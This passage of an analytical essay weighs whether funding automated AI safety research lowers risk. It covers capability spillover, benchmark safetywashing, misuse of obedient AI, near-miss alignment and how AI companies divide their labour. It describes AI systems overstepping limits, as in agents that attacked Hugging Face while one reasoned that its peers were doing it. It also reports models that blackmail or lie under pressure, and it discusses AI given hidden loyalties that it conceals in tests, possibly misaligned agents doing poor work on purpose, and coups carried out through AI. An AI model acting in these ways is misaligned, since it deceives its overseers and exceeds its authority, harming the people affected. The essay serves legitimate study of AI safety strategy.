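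The Checking premise therefore holds in part. People can check failures that they can reproduce, and training methods for which they have several independent tests, as in the study of ten failures. But nobody has yet shown that people can check an overall verdict that a system is safe when the system is more capable than they are. The foundation could spend its hours only on work that people can check, but a company might still treat a long list of repaired failures as evidence that no others remain.

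## Whether safety work speeds up AI capabilities

Safety research that is correct, and that people can check, may still do harm if it brings powerful AI sooner. This capability spillover can happen in four ways:

- A safety technique makes AI models more useful, so companies earn more from them and invest more in the next ones.
- Tools built for automated safety research also work for capabilities research.
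- A system that has become safer, or seems so, reaches the public earlier or more widely than it otherwise would have.
- People present capabilities work as safety work, so labour meant for safety goes into making AI more powerful.

The Spillover premise holds only if the safety gains outweigh all of these together.

### Training on human feedback

The best-known safety technique that made models more useful is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People rate a model's answers, a second model learns to predict the ratings, and training rewards the first model for answers that the second one rates highly. Paul Christiano worked on RLHF at OpenAI between 2017 and 2020, as groundwork for harder methods such as debate. In late 2022 OpenAI released ChatGPT, which it had trained with RLHF, and many people in AI safety wondered whether the field had helped start an AI race.

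In *Thoughts on the Impact of RLHF Research*, Christiano (2023) defended RLHF research by arguing that researchers could not productively study the harder problems of alignment until someone had built the basic solution. He also thought that RLHF had so far mattered little to companies' profits, because training a model to imitate good answers worked nearly as well, and that others would have developed RLHF anyway as it became more valuable. His "wild" guess was that he had sped up AI progress by a few tenths of a percent in those years and brought powerful AI a few days closer.

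In the comments under *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, one critic estimated a far larger effect on capabilities. He considered RLHF nearly the only difference between ChatGPT and the older GPT-3, and guessed that ChatGPT had advanced capabilities as much as an extra $10 billion of investment would have, by making Google and Microsoft compete and raising OpenAI's value. Christiano replied that ChatGPT succeeded mainly because it was a conversational assistant that anyone could easily try, at a time when few people had noticed how good language models had become. He also said that the team behind ChatGPT would have found RLHF or something equally good without him. Both estimates are guesses, and we can't test them by rerunning those years without RLHF.

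*Don't accelerate problems you're trying to solve* (2023), a reply by the AI safety company Conjecture, rejects the defence that others would have done the work anyway. Conjecture argues that so few people work at the frontier of machine learning that a useful idea can go unused for years. For example, chain-of-thought prompting, which gets a model to write out its reasoning before it answers, was for a few years known mainly to a small circle around the game AI Dungeon. Conjecture also argues that small early steps have large effects later because progress is roughly exponential, and that small steps add up if every alignment researcher excuses their own.

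The point about exponential progress depends on whether the early step raises capability once or raises its growth rate. Suppose that capability doubles every year and that a new technique raises it by 1% today. Every later level of capability then arrives about five days sooner, whether it was one year away or ten, even though the absolute gap in capability keeps growing. If the technique instead attracts investment that raises the growth rate by 1%, a level ten years away arrives 36 days sooner, and one twenty years away arrives 72 days sooner. Christiano's estimate of a few days fits a one-off head start, while his critic was describing a lasting increase in investment. Conjecture is right that small steps add up, though. If a hundred people each brought powerful AI four days closer, it would arrive more than a year sooner.

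### When a project reduces risk

Let *R* be the risk of catastrophe, *S* the progress made on safety and *C* the progress made on capabilities. Risk falls as *S* rises and rises as *C* rises. A project that adds a small amount ΔS of safety and ΔC of capability changes the risk by about

ΔR ≈ (∂R/∂S) ΔS + (∂R/∂C) ΔC,

where ∂R/∂S, the change in risk per unit of safety, is negative. If the project adds any capability, it reduces risk when

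ΔS/ΔC > (∂R/∂C) / (−∂R/∂S).

The left side is how much safety the project adds for each unit of capability it adds. The right side is how much safety is needed to offset one unit of capability.

Suppose, for illustration, that a project adds 3 units of safety and 4 of capability, a ratio of 0.75. If a unit of safety reduces risk twice as much as a unit of capability raises it, the ratio only has to exceed 0.5, so the project reduces risk. If the two units matter equally, the ratio has to exceed 1, so the project raises risk.

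Only progress that would not have happened without the project should count. If three of the four units of capability would have arrived just as soon anyway, the project is responsible for one, and it reduces risk under both assumptions. But safety progress that would have happened anyway should be excluded too. The table measures risk in units of the harm that one unit of capability does.

| Progress the project is responsible for | Change in risk if a unit of safety is worth two of capability | Change in risk if they are worth the same |
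|---|---|---|
| All of it: 3 of safety, 4 of capability | −2 | +1 |
| All the safety but a quarter of the capability: 3 and 1 | −5 | −2 |
| A quarter of both: 0.75 and 1 | −0.5 | +0.25 |

The verdicts in the last row are the same as in the first, only smaller. This is a problem for Christiano's defence. Another commenter told him that his work made no difference if others would have developed RLHF anyway, and did harm if they would not have. That goes a little too far, because the benefits may have been less inevitable than the harms. For instance, a company that adopted RLHF to improve its products might never have studied debate. But someone who says that the acceleration would have happened anyway has to explain why the safety benefit would not have.

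People also disagree about how much safety progress it takes to offset a given advance in capabilities. Someone who thinks alignment needs decades of theory will think every lost month matters a lot. Christiano thinks delay achieves less than it seems to. He argues that if people had avoided RLHF, they would have underestimated AI for longer, and progress would then have sped up abruptly when they noticed. Conjecture replies that revealing what existing models can do is itself a way of discovering capabilities.

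Some critics doubt that RLHF added any safety. *RLHF is the worst possible thing done when facing the alignment problem* rejects the idea that people's approval of a model's actions reflects an "alignment trait" that training can raise faster than the model's capabilities. If that is right, ΔS for RLHF may be close to zero, and almost any acceleration of capabilities would have been too much.

### Tools that serve both kinds of research

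If someone replaced the honesty benchmarks in Chen and colleagues' experiment with programming benchmarks, much the same software would search for ways to make models better at programming. A leading AI company probably has such software already, so it would gain little. A smaller company might gain more if the researchers published everything.

The spillover could be much larger for conceptual research, because agents are still bad at it and everyone wants them to improve. Marius Hobbhahn, who leads Apollo Research, wants funders to encourage safety projects that could each use $100 million or more of automated labour. He calls automated conceptual alignment research the "holy grail" of such projects. He says current models seem to give some answer rather than a good one, and he expects them to improve rapidly once someone finds good tasks to train them on. But he warns that this progress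 could also help capabilities research that depends on judgement, a worry Cotton-Barratt shares.

Hobbhahn would fund the attempts anyway. He says most AI companies' plans for aligning superintelligence rely on automated research, so somebody will have to do this at some point. He also expects some of the gains to be specific to safety. Training a model to program also makes it better at computer security, but extra training on security still helps, and training on alignment research might work the same way. He proposes that recipients of such grants be more careful about what they publish and be willing to shut the project down if it speeds up capabilities more than alignment.

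The safeguard on publication conflicts with his general rule that grant recipients must publish their methods in enough detail for others to repeat them. The safeguard also does little inside an AI company, where capabilities researchers can learn of the work without a publication. Keeping the promise to shut down requires comparing progress on alignment with progress on capabilities, but conceptual alignment research has no agreed measure of progress.

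His grants would at least give the funder chances to stop. In his example, a funder first pays $5 million, then $14 million, then $108 million, and each increase depends on evidence that more spending buys more safety. The funder could also check at each step whether the agents had become better at research outside safety. If they had improved as much at other research as at safety research, the funder would have a reason not to make the next payment.

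### Safer systems and wider release

A real improvement in safety can also increase the danger, even if everyone estimates the remaining risk correctly. Suppose a company will release a system if the risk of catastrophe is below 5%, but the public, which would bear most of the harm, would accept only 1%. The risk is initially 8%, so the company holds the system back. Safety research then cuts the risk to 4%, and the company releases it. The public now faces a 4% risk from a system that would otherwise not have been released.

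If the company would have released the system at 8%, the same research halves the risk. So the effect depends on whether safety problems are keeping the system off the market, as they often will be for commercial agents. Few businesses would let an agent handle their email if any stranger could take control of it by sending a message, so a method that made agents resistant to planted instructions would lead businesses to use many more of them.

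In *Why I think it's net harmful to do technical safety research*, Remmelt Ellen concludes that safety researchers should not work at the leading AI companies. He argues that methods for inspecting and aligning models help companies turn those models into products, and that research on dangerous capabilities can inspire colleagues to build those capabilities. A company that looks serious about safety also finds it easier to recruit idealistic engineers, lobby politicians and attract customers.

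The careers advisers at 80,000 Hours disagreed, replying that a job at such a company can be the best step for some of their readers. Another commenter argued that if safety-minded people turned these jobs down, less committed people would take them and the companies would care less about safety. That argument may hold for people, but it is much weaker for AI labour, because an agent assigned to safety research does not argue with its managers or resign in protest. The research itself therefore has to be valuable enough to outweigh the commercial help it provides.

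### Capabilities work under a safety label

Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), in *Safetywashing*, studied how easily people could pass off capabilities progress as safety progress. They gave 26 chat models a capabilities score based on twelve benchmarks of knowledge and reasoning. They weighted the benchmark results so that this single score captured as much of the variation between models as possible, which was about 71%. They then checked whether higher-scoring models also did better on safety benchmarks. A correlation of 100% means that a safety benchmark ranks the models in the same order as the capabilities score, and −100% means the reverse order.

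| Benchmark | What a high score is meant to show | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| QuALITY, used in research on scalable oversight | Correct answers about long texts | 88.8% |
| ETHICS | Knowledge of everyday moral norms | 82.2% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 81.2% |
| MT-Bench | Answers that people prefer | 78.7% |
| Human-written jailbreaks | Resisting disguised harmful requests | −31.4% |
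| Sycophancy | Not repeating the user's preferred answer | −66.8% |
| WMDP, biosecurity part | Lacking knowledge useful for biological weapons | −87.5% |

For comparison, the capabilities benchmarks had an average correlation of 67.5% with one another. Ren and colleagues concluded that around half of the safety benchmarks largely tracked general capability. A company could therefore train a larger model, report a better score on one of these benchmarks and call the improvement progress on safety.

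Ren and colleagues describe three reasons capabilities work gets labelled as safety work. People assume that whatever a safety team publishes is about safety, companies want to look responsible, and researchers want grants from funders who care about safety. Only the last two require an intention to mislead. Ren and colleagues recommend that anyone who publishes a safety benchmark also report its correlation with capability. They would rather researchers worked on problems that don't go away as models grow.

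A high correlation shows that more capable models do better on a test, but a method that raises one model's score need not make that model more capable. Ren and colleagues mention that researchers can separate the two by holding the model constant, but say that people soon abandon such norms once a benchmark becomes popular. A low or negative correlation shows only that larger models do not automatically do better on the test, so a project could still have spillover. Conceptual work on goals and agency has no benchmarks to correlate, so I doubt that these results support Ren and colleagues' further conclusion that alignment theory is a "counterproductive" guide for research.

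Later work supports the main finding and shows that better measures are possible. *The MASK Benchmark* (2025) separates honesty (whether a model avoids contradicting its own beliefs under pressure) from accuracy (whether those beliefs are true). Across 27 models, those trained with more computing power tended to be more accurate (a correlation of 87.3%) but less honest (a correlation of −59.9%). A company that reported only accuracy could therefore claim its models were becoming more truthful while they lied more.

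*Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models on four benchmarks for the safety of agents. In one, models judge whether records of agents' actions are unsafe. The benchmark's usual score correlated at 0.76 with general knowledge, but the share of harmless records that models correctly recognised correlated at only 0.16. A program that answered "unsafe" every time would have beaten five of the 21 models on the usual score. In tests with fictional scenarios, models with more knowledge were more likely to use blackmail or leak information.

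Wang and colleagues also found that such correlations can be unstable. An apparent trade-off between two kinds of safety, with a correlation of −0.64 among seven models, vanished when they tested 18. Ren and colleagues used 26 models, which is better but still few. *Safetywashing* is therefore more useful as a reason to check each measure than as a permanent list of good and bad benchmarks. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (2026), a review of how AI agents fail, concludes more hopefully that capability and safety are only partly correlated, and that training aimed at safety made agents much less vulnerable than greater capability alone would have.

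Automation adds a way for capabilities work to be labelled as safety work unintentionally. If a company tells its agents to raise a model's TruthfulQA score, they may find that teaching the model more facts works best. The safety score would rise, but the safety team would have spent its budget making the model more knowledgeable. Chen and colleagues checked that their agents' methods had not badly damaged the models' general abilities. The same kind of check could also show when a method had improved those abilities.

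### Which research is easier to automate

The reader who commented under Carlsmith's essay gave a second reason, besides measurability, why capabilities research may be easier to automate. Researchers can nearly always try again after a capabilities project fails, but they may not get that chance after a failure of alignment. He expects the people least worried about this difference to push ahead fastest, so he sees no solution except laws or social pressure to slow capabilities research.

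Carlsmith largely agrees, and thinks that holding capabilities back would remain extremely important even if people automated alignment research. The gap may be smaller than the commenter suggests, because ordinary science needs judgement too. Another commenter describes finding two figures for how quickly the brain reabsorbs certain chemicals, one about ten times the other. Repeating the measurements would not have explained the difference, because one experiment had probably measured something else. Capabilities researchers also face puzzles like this, so companies have a commercial reason to build agents that can solve them.

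If the commenter is right, AI labour may not be enough for safety research to keep up. That is a reason to slow capabilities research, but it does not show that the hours spent on safety do harm through spillover or otherwise. Suppose that agents make capabilities research ten times as fast and safety research three times as fast. Safety falls behind, and everyone might be better off if nobody had automated either. But taking the agents off safety research would make things worse, because safety research would return to its old pace while capabilities research still ran at ten times its old speed.

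### Which projects pass the test

Carlsmith expects spillover to be small next to direct spending on capabilities, so he does not think it should restrict safety projects much. Christiano made a similar point about how few people work on safety. This is a good argument for a small research group, but it weakens as automation succeeds, because a company that put a third of its agents on safety research closely resembling capabilities research would no longer be making a small contribution to capabilities. The test also compares a project's spillover with its own safety benefit, and a small project may have little of either.

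If a company moves agents from capabilities research to safety research, the move is likely to lower risk even if the safety work also advances capabilities. Suppose a block of agent-hours would have produced 10 units of capability progress in capabilities research, but produces 3 units of safety progress and 4 of capability progress in safety research. The move adds 3 units of safety progress and reduces capability progress by 6, so it lowers risk however people weigh the two. This holds as long as the company does not buy more computing power to replace the agents it moved.

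The foundation cannot rely on this, because it buys its hours. Its payment helps an AI company, but it would pay the same for agents that protected hospitals, so the payment doesn't affect the comparison between the two uses. The research itself does affect it, because protecting hospitals adds almost nothing to capabilities, while the research's 3 units of safety and 4 of capability would raise risk on some plausible assumptions.

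The foundation would do best to fund research on failures that persist or get worse as models grow, such as sycophancy, blackmail and lying under pressure. Scaling alone is unlikely to fix these, so more of the safety gain is due to the project. Some remedies even make models less useful rather than speeding up capabilities. Chen and colleagues' methods, for example, lowered scores for following instructions, which a company would not welcome. Audits that look for such failures should also be beneficial under most assumptions, unless a company is waiting for a clean audit before it releases something dangerous.

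Research on scalable oversight and on learning from weak teachers aims to get models to do what people want on difficult tasks. As with RLHF before it, this research could be essential for aligning stronger systems, and it would also help companies train more capable ones. It is not robustly beneficial, because Christiano's view of RLHF supports funding it and Conjecture's counts against it.

Projects to raise scores that mostly track capability are unjustified on nearly any assumption, because the next larger model would have brought the same safety gain. Training agents to be better researchers in general is also hard to justify with a safety budget, since companies already have strong reasons to pay for it. Automating conceptual alignment research is the hardest case to judge, because both the benefit and the spillover into capabilities could be very large. A funder might reasonably take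 that risk, but should first decide who will test the agents on research outside safety and what result would end the project.

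## Whether more controllable AI is good whoever controls it

The Control premise could fail even if the research succeeds, people can check it, and it does little to advance AI capabilities. Obedient AI would be as useful to someone planning to seize power as to someone protecting a hospital.

### When obedience raises the risk

*Misalignment or misuse?* (Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2025) considers an AI that surpasses people at virtually all intellectual work. Such an AI may take power from humanity if it is misaligned, because power helps with almost any goal. If it is aligned, the people it obeys could use it to take power for themselves. Misuse on that scale needs a plan with many steps, which nobody can carry out with a system that does not reliably follow instructions. Alignment research may therefore reduce the risk of an AI takeover while increasing the risk of misuse.

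They think the conflict may be avoidable. An AI aligned with a small group may ignore everyone else's interests, but one aligned with everyone who matters morally would take all their interests into account. Alignment also comes in degrees. A system could be aligned enough not to seize power for itself without being obedient enough to seize it for its owner. The reverse is also possible, and a very powerful system might need to obey only one terrible order to do great harm.

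A simple model shows what the disagreement turns on. Let *u* be the probability that a powerful AI is misaligned, *t* the probability that a misaligned one takes power, and *m* the probability that the people controlling an aligned one misuse it catastrophically. If the two catastrophes are equally bad, the total risk is

*ut* + (1 − *u*)*m*.

Alignment research lowers *u*, which reduces the total risk if *t* is greater than *m* and increases it if *t* is smaller. Suppose that research cuts *u* from 40% to 20%, and that *m* is 10%. Someone who puts *t* at 50% will calculate that the risk falls from 26% to 18%, while someone who puts *t* at 5% will find that it rises from 8% to 9%. If misuse would be *h* times as bad as a takeover by AI, the research helps only when *t* > *hm*.

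The model assumes a company will build the AI either way. If the company would hold back a system it could not control, successful research would add the whole 18%. The model also treats a misaligned AI as useless to a would-be dictator, which may be wrong.

### Coups without supporters

Dictators need soldiers, officials and workers, any of whom may refuse to cooperate. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) describes three ways AI much more advanced than today's could remove this obstacle. Leaders could replace people with AI systems loyal only to them. They could have AI systems built with secret loyalties, which the systems hide in every test and act on later. Or a few people could keep the strongest AI to themselves and use it to design weapons, plan strategy and break into military computers.

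Automating research could make it easier to build secret loyalties into AI. In one of Forethought's scenarios, a company replaces its senior engineers with AI trained to follow any legal instruction. The head of the company could order these agents to make the next generation of AI secretly loyal to him. Each generation could pass this loyalty to the next, until AI loyal to him controlled military robots. No human employee would have to know. The people who now do alignment research at AI companies could notice such an order and report it, so replacing them with obedient agents would remove a safeguard.

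Leaving AI misaligned would not prevent coups. Forethought points out that an AI that only pretended to be loyal might help a coup succeed and then seize power itself. Only obvious misalignment would be likely to deter the plotters.

Forethought recommends that developers train AI systems to follow the law and to refuse to help with coups or to insert secret loyalties. It also recommends that independent groups audit models for such loyalties, and that governments buy military AI from several suppliers so that no single person directs enough of it to take over. Some of this work is alignment research. If AI agents found a reliable way to detect hidden goals, it could work both on goals that arose by accident in training and on goals that someone had planted.

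Many safety researchers want AI to be corrigible, meaning that people can correct it or change its goals. A corrigible AI lets an honest developer fix a mistake, but it also lets anyone who takes over the company give it new goals. An AI that resisted that person might also resist an honest developer's corrections.

### Techniques that help a malicious operator

Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung examine which of the main techniques would make catastrophic misuse easier. They call this question "necessarily speculative" because nobody can test it on the systems in question.

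| Technique | What it does | Likely effect on misuse |
|---|---|---|
| Learning from feedback, including RLHF and constitutional AI (where an AI gives the feedback) | Trains a model towards preferred behaviour | Easier, because whoever trains the model chooses the preferences |
| Representation engineering | Changes behaviour by altering a model's internal activity | Easier, because the same method can make a model less honest |
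| Corrigibility | Lets people correct the system | Easier, because the system can serve any new goal |
| Robustness | Keeps behaviour stable when inputs are strange or hostile | No easier directly, and jailbreaks become harder |
| Closed-ended goals | Limits a goal in time and scope | No easier in principle |

The developers of constitutional AI warned that it makes it "easier to train pernicious systems". Companies also use the same techniques to make models refuse dangerous requests, but Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung argue that users still find ways round the refusals and that a little further training can cheaply remove them. They also think that a model nobody had trained to be helpful would be much less dangerous to begin with.

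How much a technique helps depends on who can apply it. Anyone who can talk to a model can try to jailbreak it, but retraining it requires special access, and altering its internal activity normally requires the company's own access. If the company publishes the model's weights (the numbers that make up the model), anyone can do all three.

Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung also distinguish an AI whose goals match its operator's today from one whose goals keep matching when the operator's goals change. The second kind is less likely to drift out of control, but a malicious operator could use it for longer and more complicated plans. A perfectly robust system would also be hard to redirect if its goals were badly chosen.

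Many social measures would plausibly reduce both takeover and misuse, such as less racing between companies, risk assessments by outsiders before release, and checks on who is buying access. In the model above, such measures can lower *m*, which makes alignment research more likely to help.

### Nearly aligned AI and extreme suffering

People who give priority to preventing extreme suffering have a different worry. They fear that alignment research might get an AI's goals almost right, with results worse than if nobody had tried. Brian Tomasik sets out the argument in an essay on near misses on his website, Reducing Suffering:

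1. An AI indifferent to people, such as one that only wants to make as many paperclips as possible, has no interest of its own in creating minds like ours.
2. Alignment research moves an AI's goals towards human values, which makes it more likely that they end up close but wrong.
3. Some AIs with nearly right goals would create enormous numbers of suffering minds.
4. So research that brings AI closer to human values without reaching them may cause more suffering than no research.

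His extreme case is an AI that has a perfect description of what humanity values, but an error turns a plus sign into a minus, so the AI would fill every galaxy it could reach with whatever people consider worst. In a milder case, people ask for as many happy creatures as possible, but the AI slightly misunderstands happiness and creates minds with severe depression or anxiety.

Small errors sometimes reverse an instruction. In 2016 an aide to John Podesta, Hillary Clinton's presidential campaign chairman, asked the campaign's computer staff about a suspicious email. One of them meant to reply that it was "illegitimate" but typed "legitimate", and hackers got into Podesta's account. Either a correct reply or an unintelligible one would have prevented this.

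Tomasik uses a rough calculation to explain why the risk could matter even if it is tiny. Suppose the future will by default contain a millionth of the physically possible suffering. An AI designed to reduce suffering could prevent at most that millionth, while one with that goal reversed would produce the maximum. If the chance of a reversal were one in 100,000, the expected harm would be ten times the largest possible benefit. Someone who wanted to maximise happiness would reach a different answer, because the future might by default contain little of the possible happiness, leaving far more to gain.

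The argument assumes, among other things, that an indifferent AI would cause little suffering. Tomasik himself doubts this, since such an AI might simulate creatures in agony if the simulations were useful to it, whereas a nearly aligned AI might at least avoid torture. Programmers could also guard against a reversed sign in the AI's goal, for instance by having independent teams specify the goal. Tomasik has no firm opinion on whether near misses are worse overall.

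The effect of more alignment research also depends on how much progress has already been made. The risk of a near miss is roughly zero with no alignment research and zero with perfect alignment research, so it must peak somewhere in between. More research increases the risk before the peak and reduces it afterwards. Companies want their products to do roughly what people ask, so they will aim at human goals whether or not a foundation pays for safety research. If that alone brings AI close enough for a near miss, further research is more likely to reduce the risk, but nobody knows where the peak is.

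Tomasik suggests research on avoiding near misses, rather than simply doing more or less alignment research. The Foundational Research Institute's *Suffering focused AI safety* (2016) similarly proposes trying to avoid the worst outcomes, which may be easier than achieving one very good outcome and could appeal to people with many different values. *Claims about counterfactual value of interventions given AI assistance should be consistent* points out that people who discount research on suffering because aligned AIs could do it later should discount human alignment research too, since leading alignment plans also hand that work to AIs.

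### When aligning each system is not enough

Großmann (2026) argues in *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* that AI systems might do harm together even if every one is aligned and every operator means well. This is the last of his three claims. The first is that human values do not provide a single fixed target, since people disagree, their values change, and AI may change them further. The second is that even with a fixed target, no general method can guarantee that a complex system will meet it in every situation. He accepts that people can achieve narrow objectives under restricted conditions, so the first two claims do not rule out much of the work in Chen and colleagues' experiment.

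His third claim is that alignment "does not compose", meaning that aligned systems may form a harmful group, and an aligned group may do harm once it interacts with people and institutions. For example, anyone can comment on a public consultation, but writing comments takes time, so officials can usually read what arrives. If agents each help a user write a lawful comment, the officials may receive more than they can handle, even though no agent has disobeyed anyone.

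Großmann also cites experiments on groups of AI agents. In one, groups built from models trained to follow Anthropic's written principles achieved business goals better than single agents but performed worse on ethical criteria. In another, agents that tended to conform drove a population towards the opposite of their default opinions.

This is the weakest step in his argument. As he admits, none of the experiments shows that the agents were perfectly aligned before they interacted, so the groups may have behaved badly because their members were already flawed. The same is true of a real case he mentions, in which OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. One agent recognised that the attack was outside its intended scope, but reasoned, "peers doing it. We should continue". Its peers clearly influenced it, but a well-aligned agent would have stopped even if its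 peers continued. The overloaded consultation is better support because it does not depend on any agent being misaligned.

Großmann concludes that society should invest in resilience now instead of waiting for a solution to alignment. He also says that much alignment research provides useful insight into how models fail. His argument counts against alignment research only where it takes labour or attention from other protections.

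### Protecting people from AI they do not control

Cotra suggests some of those possible protections. She told 80,000 Hours how she would use AI labour in what she calls crunch time, when AI greatly speeds up AI research but people still control it. She puts alignment first because everything else depends on it. She would also have AI find and repair weaknesses in power grids and weapons systems before attackers find them. AI could also help detect new pathogens, develop treatments and manufacture protective equipment. She adds tools to help people find the truth together, agree on policies, and negotiate over questions such as how to divide the resources of space.

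She compares this with the history of the car, which helped criminals but also the police. She recognises that the comparison is only partly reassuring, because society had decades to adapt to cars and might have only a year or two to adapt to this.

The value of these kinds of work depends less on who holds the most powerful AI, though to different degrees. Protective equipment works against a pathogen whoever released it. Repairing a weakness in a military computer keeps out foreign hackers, a rogue AI, and an AI company's own chief executive. But whoever finds the weakness also gains a way in, so the benefit depends on repairing it before anyone exploits it. Evaluations can show the public that a system is dangerous, provided the company that owns it cannot suppress the results. The value of tools for collective decisions depends more on who runs them, since a government could take an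 AI that is good at finding policies people agree on and use it to make its own policies sound agreeable.

The interviewer, Rob Wiblin, suggested that alignment might be the worst use of AI labour, because people would be asking a possibly hostile AI to align itself. Cotra replied that the same problem affects the rest of her list. An AI that wanted the option of threatening people with a biological weapon would have reason to do poor work on biological defence, and one hiding its goals would not want people to reason better and discover them. The defensive work therefore also needs trustworthy or carefully supervised agents.

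AI labour is also poorly suited to some of these tasks. Cotra gives moral philosophy, negotiation and policy design as examples. Stockpiles of masks and vaccines take a long time to build, so people may have to start on them before AI can help much.

### What a mixed portfolio gives up

The foundation's alternative to safety research, protecting hospitals from intrusion, is one of these defensive uses. The foundation could split its million hours between that work and safety research. The table gives invented values for the result, with leaving the agents idle set at 0.

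| Use of the hours | Misaligned AI is the main danger | The holder abuses an obedient AI | Outside attackers are the main danger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment only | 10 | −4 | 2 |
| Defence only | 2 | 3 | 6 |
| 40% alignment, 60% defence | 5.2 | 0.2 | 4.4 |

With these numbers, the mixture is better than idle agents in all three scenarios, while alignment alone is not. The mixture stops being better in all three once alignment takes more than about 43% of the hours. It also gives up almost half the benefit in the first scenario, the one that worries most alignment researchers. Defence alone does better than the mixture in the other two scenarios, so the mixture is not robustly beneficial by that comparison, and a funder who adds alignment research to a defensive programme is still betting that misaligned AI is a serious danger.

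The table probably overstates what is lost by moving hours from alignment to defence, because it assumes that every hour is worth as much as the last. Extra hours on failures like those Chen and colleagues studied would soon add little, so the foundation could move many of them to defence without losing much. It could also make the −4 less severe by choosing alignment research that is less useful to a malicious holder, such as work on robustness and audits for secret loyalties.

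However, dividing the hours does not protect against misalignment that nobody notices, because misaligned agents may undermine the defensive work along with the alignment research. And if an AI became too powerful for any human defence to stop, the patched computers and stockpiled masks would not make up for the alignment research the foundation had given up.

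## Whether AI companies will put the labour on safety

The foundation can divide its own million agent-hours as it chooses, but AI companies control far more AI labour than a foundation is likely to buy. The Allocation premise fails if the companies keep nearly all of that labour on capabilities research. They have strong commercial reasons to do so, and so far only Anthropic appears to have published how much of its research effort goes to safety.

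### Crunch time

Cotra expects AI companies to face the decisive choice in "crunch time", the period when AI is speeding up AI research but people still control it. A company would then have an enormous amount of capable AI labour, which it could use either to make the next systems more powerful or to protect people from them. She told 80,000 Hours that without a deliberate slowdown, crunch time might last about twelve months and end with an AI that nobody can control. Ten years of ordinary AI progress might fit into one or two years.

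For the plan to work, people have to see the period coming, and it has to last at least six months or so. If an AI became superintelligent within days of passing some threshold, nobody would have time to reassign AI labour. The plan would also fail if the first agents to speed up AI research were good at nothing else. Cotra imagines systems that can only make later models learn from less data. A company might then know it had six months left but have no agents that could do safety research. She is somewhat reassured that much safety research resembles ordinary machine-learning work.

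When Rob Wiblin asked Cotra why the plan would most likely fail, she said that the companies would never make the shift to safety work. A company with AI labour equivalent to 100,000 very smart people might put the equivalent of only 100 on safety. That might still be more safety researchers than it had before, but it is 0.1% of the labour, and capabilities would be moving very fast. Cotra thinks this is more likely than alignment turning out to be extremely hard, or AI agents deliberately withholding their help. Carlsmith also fears that even a company that had built an alignment MVP might give it too little computing power, staff or attention, and he admits that he has no clever answer to this.

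Cotra thinks competition is the main reason companies might not move their AI labour to safety. A company that acted alone could lose its lead, and companies have not specified in their safety plans what fraction of their AI labour they would move. Large organisations are also bad at abrupt change, and Wiblin added that one might spend most of a short window debating what to do. Companies would be tempted to use their agents to make products that people want to buy, or to build a lead so large that they could challenge governments. Cotra calls the latter evil but does not rule it out.

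### Judging by how companies use people

Companies' present behaviour is another reason for doubt. They already employ many people who could do alignment research, but most of them work on something else. Transformer describes safety as a small fraction of AI research, with most resources going towards making AI faster, smarter and cheaper. When companies have AI systems as able as their researchers, they will probably divide them between safety and other work as they now divide the researchers. Companies say today that they must advance capabilities to keep up with their rivals, and they could still say so then, because the nearest rival would probably be only a few months behind.

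A company might answer that today's systems are not dangerous enough to justify the sacrifice, whereas human-level systems will be. That position is consistent, but outsiders would have to trust the company to change its behaviour just when it would have to give up the most to do so. The company could make its promise more believable by giving safety a larger share of its resources now.

A better answer is that an unchanged share might be enough. Suppose a company has 1,000 researchers and puts 5% of them, or 50, on alignment. AI then gives it the equivalent of 100,000 researchers, and it still puts 5%, now 5,000, on alignment. Labour on both alignment and capabilities has grown a hundredfold, so automation has not made alignment fall further behind. Alignment could even gain ground if a shortage of chips slowed capabilities research more than alignment research. With Cotra's numbers, by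 contrast, alignment labour would only double, from 50 to 100, while the rest would grow about 105-fold.

But a constant share keeps only the ratio of labour constant. If agents were a third as productive at alignment research as at capabilities research, the company would have to raise the share from 5% to about 14% to keep the ratio of useful work the same. The share would need to be higher still if alignment became harder as systems grew more powerful.

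### What the companies have promised and disclosed

In 2023 OpenAI promised its Superalignment team a fifth of the computing power the company had at the time, which is the best-known attempt to commit a specific amount to safety. That amount stayed the same while OpenAI's total grew. If the total doubled every year, the pledge would be 10% of it after one year and little more than 1% after four. The team may not have received even that much. Jan Leike, who co-led the team, resigned in May 2024 and complained publicly that it had sometimes struggled to get computing power. OpenAI dissolved the team the same month and does not appear to have published how much of the pledged computing power the team received.

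In a sample week in July 2026, about 6% of the computing power Anthropic used for AI research went to safety work, according to Soni's *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work*. The share was about 12% for research that AI itself carried out. Anthropic calls these figures conservative because it classified work that equally advanced safety and capabilities as capabilities work. According to Business Today, Anthropic also says that computing power is an imperfect measure because some safety research depends more on human expertise.

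If agents' time was divided like the computing power, about 3,600 of Anthropic's 30,000 agents were doing safety research. They would get through the foundation's million hours in under twelve days. The 12% share is 120 times the share in Cotra's illustration. But she was describing crunch time, with rivals close behind, and we can't tell from one ordinary week what a company would do then.

If safety received 12% of the computing power for research carried out by AI and 6% of the computing power for all research, it must have received less than 6% of the computing power for research carried out by people. So Anthropic seems to favour safety more when it assigns agents than when it assigns people. But the difference may instead arise because people probably still run the largest training jobs, which are capabilities work and use enormous numbers of chips.

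Anthropic's better-known figure, that Claude leads 26% of its AI research and development, does not show how much of that work is on safety. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that Anthropic based the rating on internal records, including Slack messages. Soni, Mint and Business Today all give a single figure for the company's AI research and development, and none gives a separate figure for safety. Anthropic presents the allocation of computing power as a different measurement. The 26% figure could therefore rise to 50% even if all of Claude's additional work went to capabilities.

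In November 2026 Anthropic also announced that it would move more than 100 staff, including senior technical leaders, to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards, as Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*. They would join dozens of technical staff it had already transferred, mostly from teams that train and run its models. At the same time it postponed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks. This is a substantial delay because, as Mathur notes, the leading American companies are often only a few months apart. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* quotes Amodei on "costly delays". The announcement came eleven days after Anthropic's shares began trading.

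This is the best evidence so far against the view that competition rules out any shift. It does not show what share of Anthropic's technical staff moved to alignment research, because Mathur does not give the total number of technical staff, and some of the transferred people will be protecting Anthropic's computers instead. It also does not show how Anthropic will allocate the labour of its AI agents.

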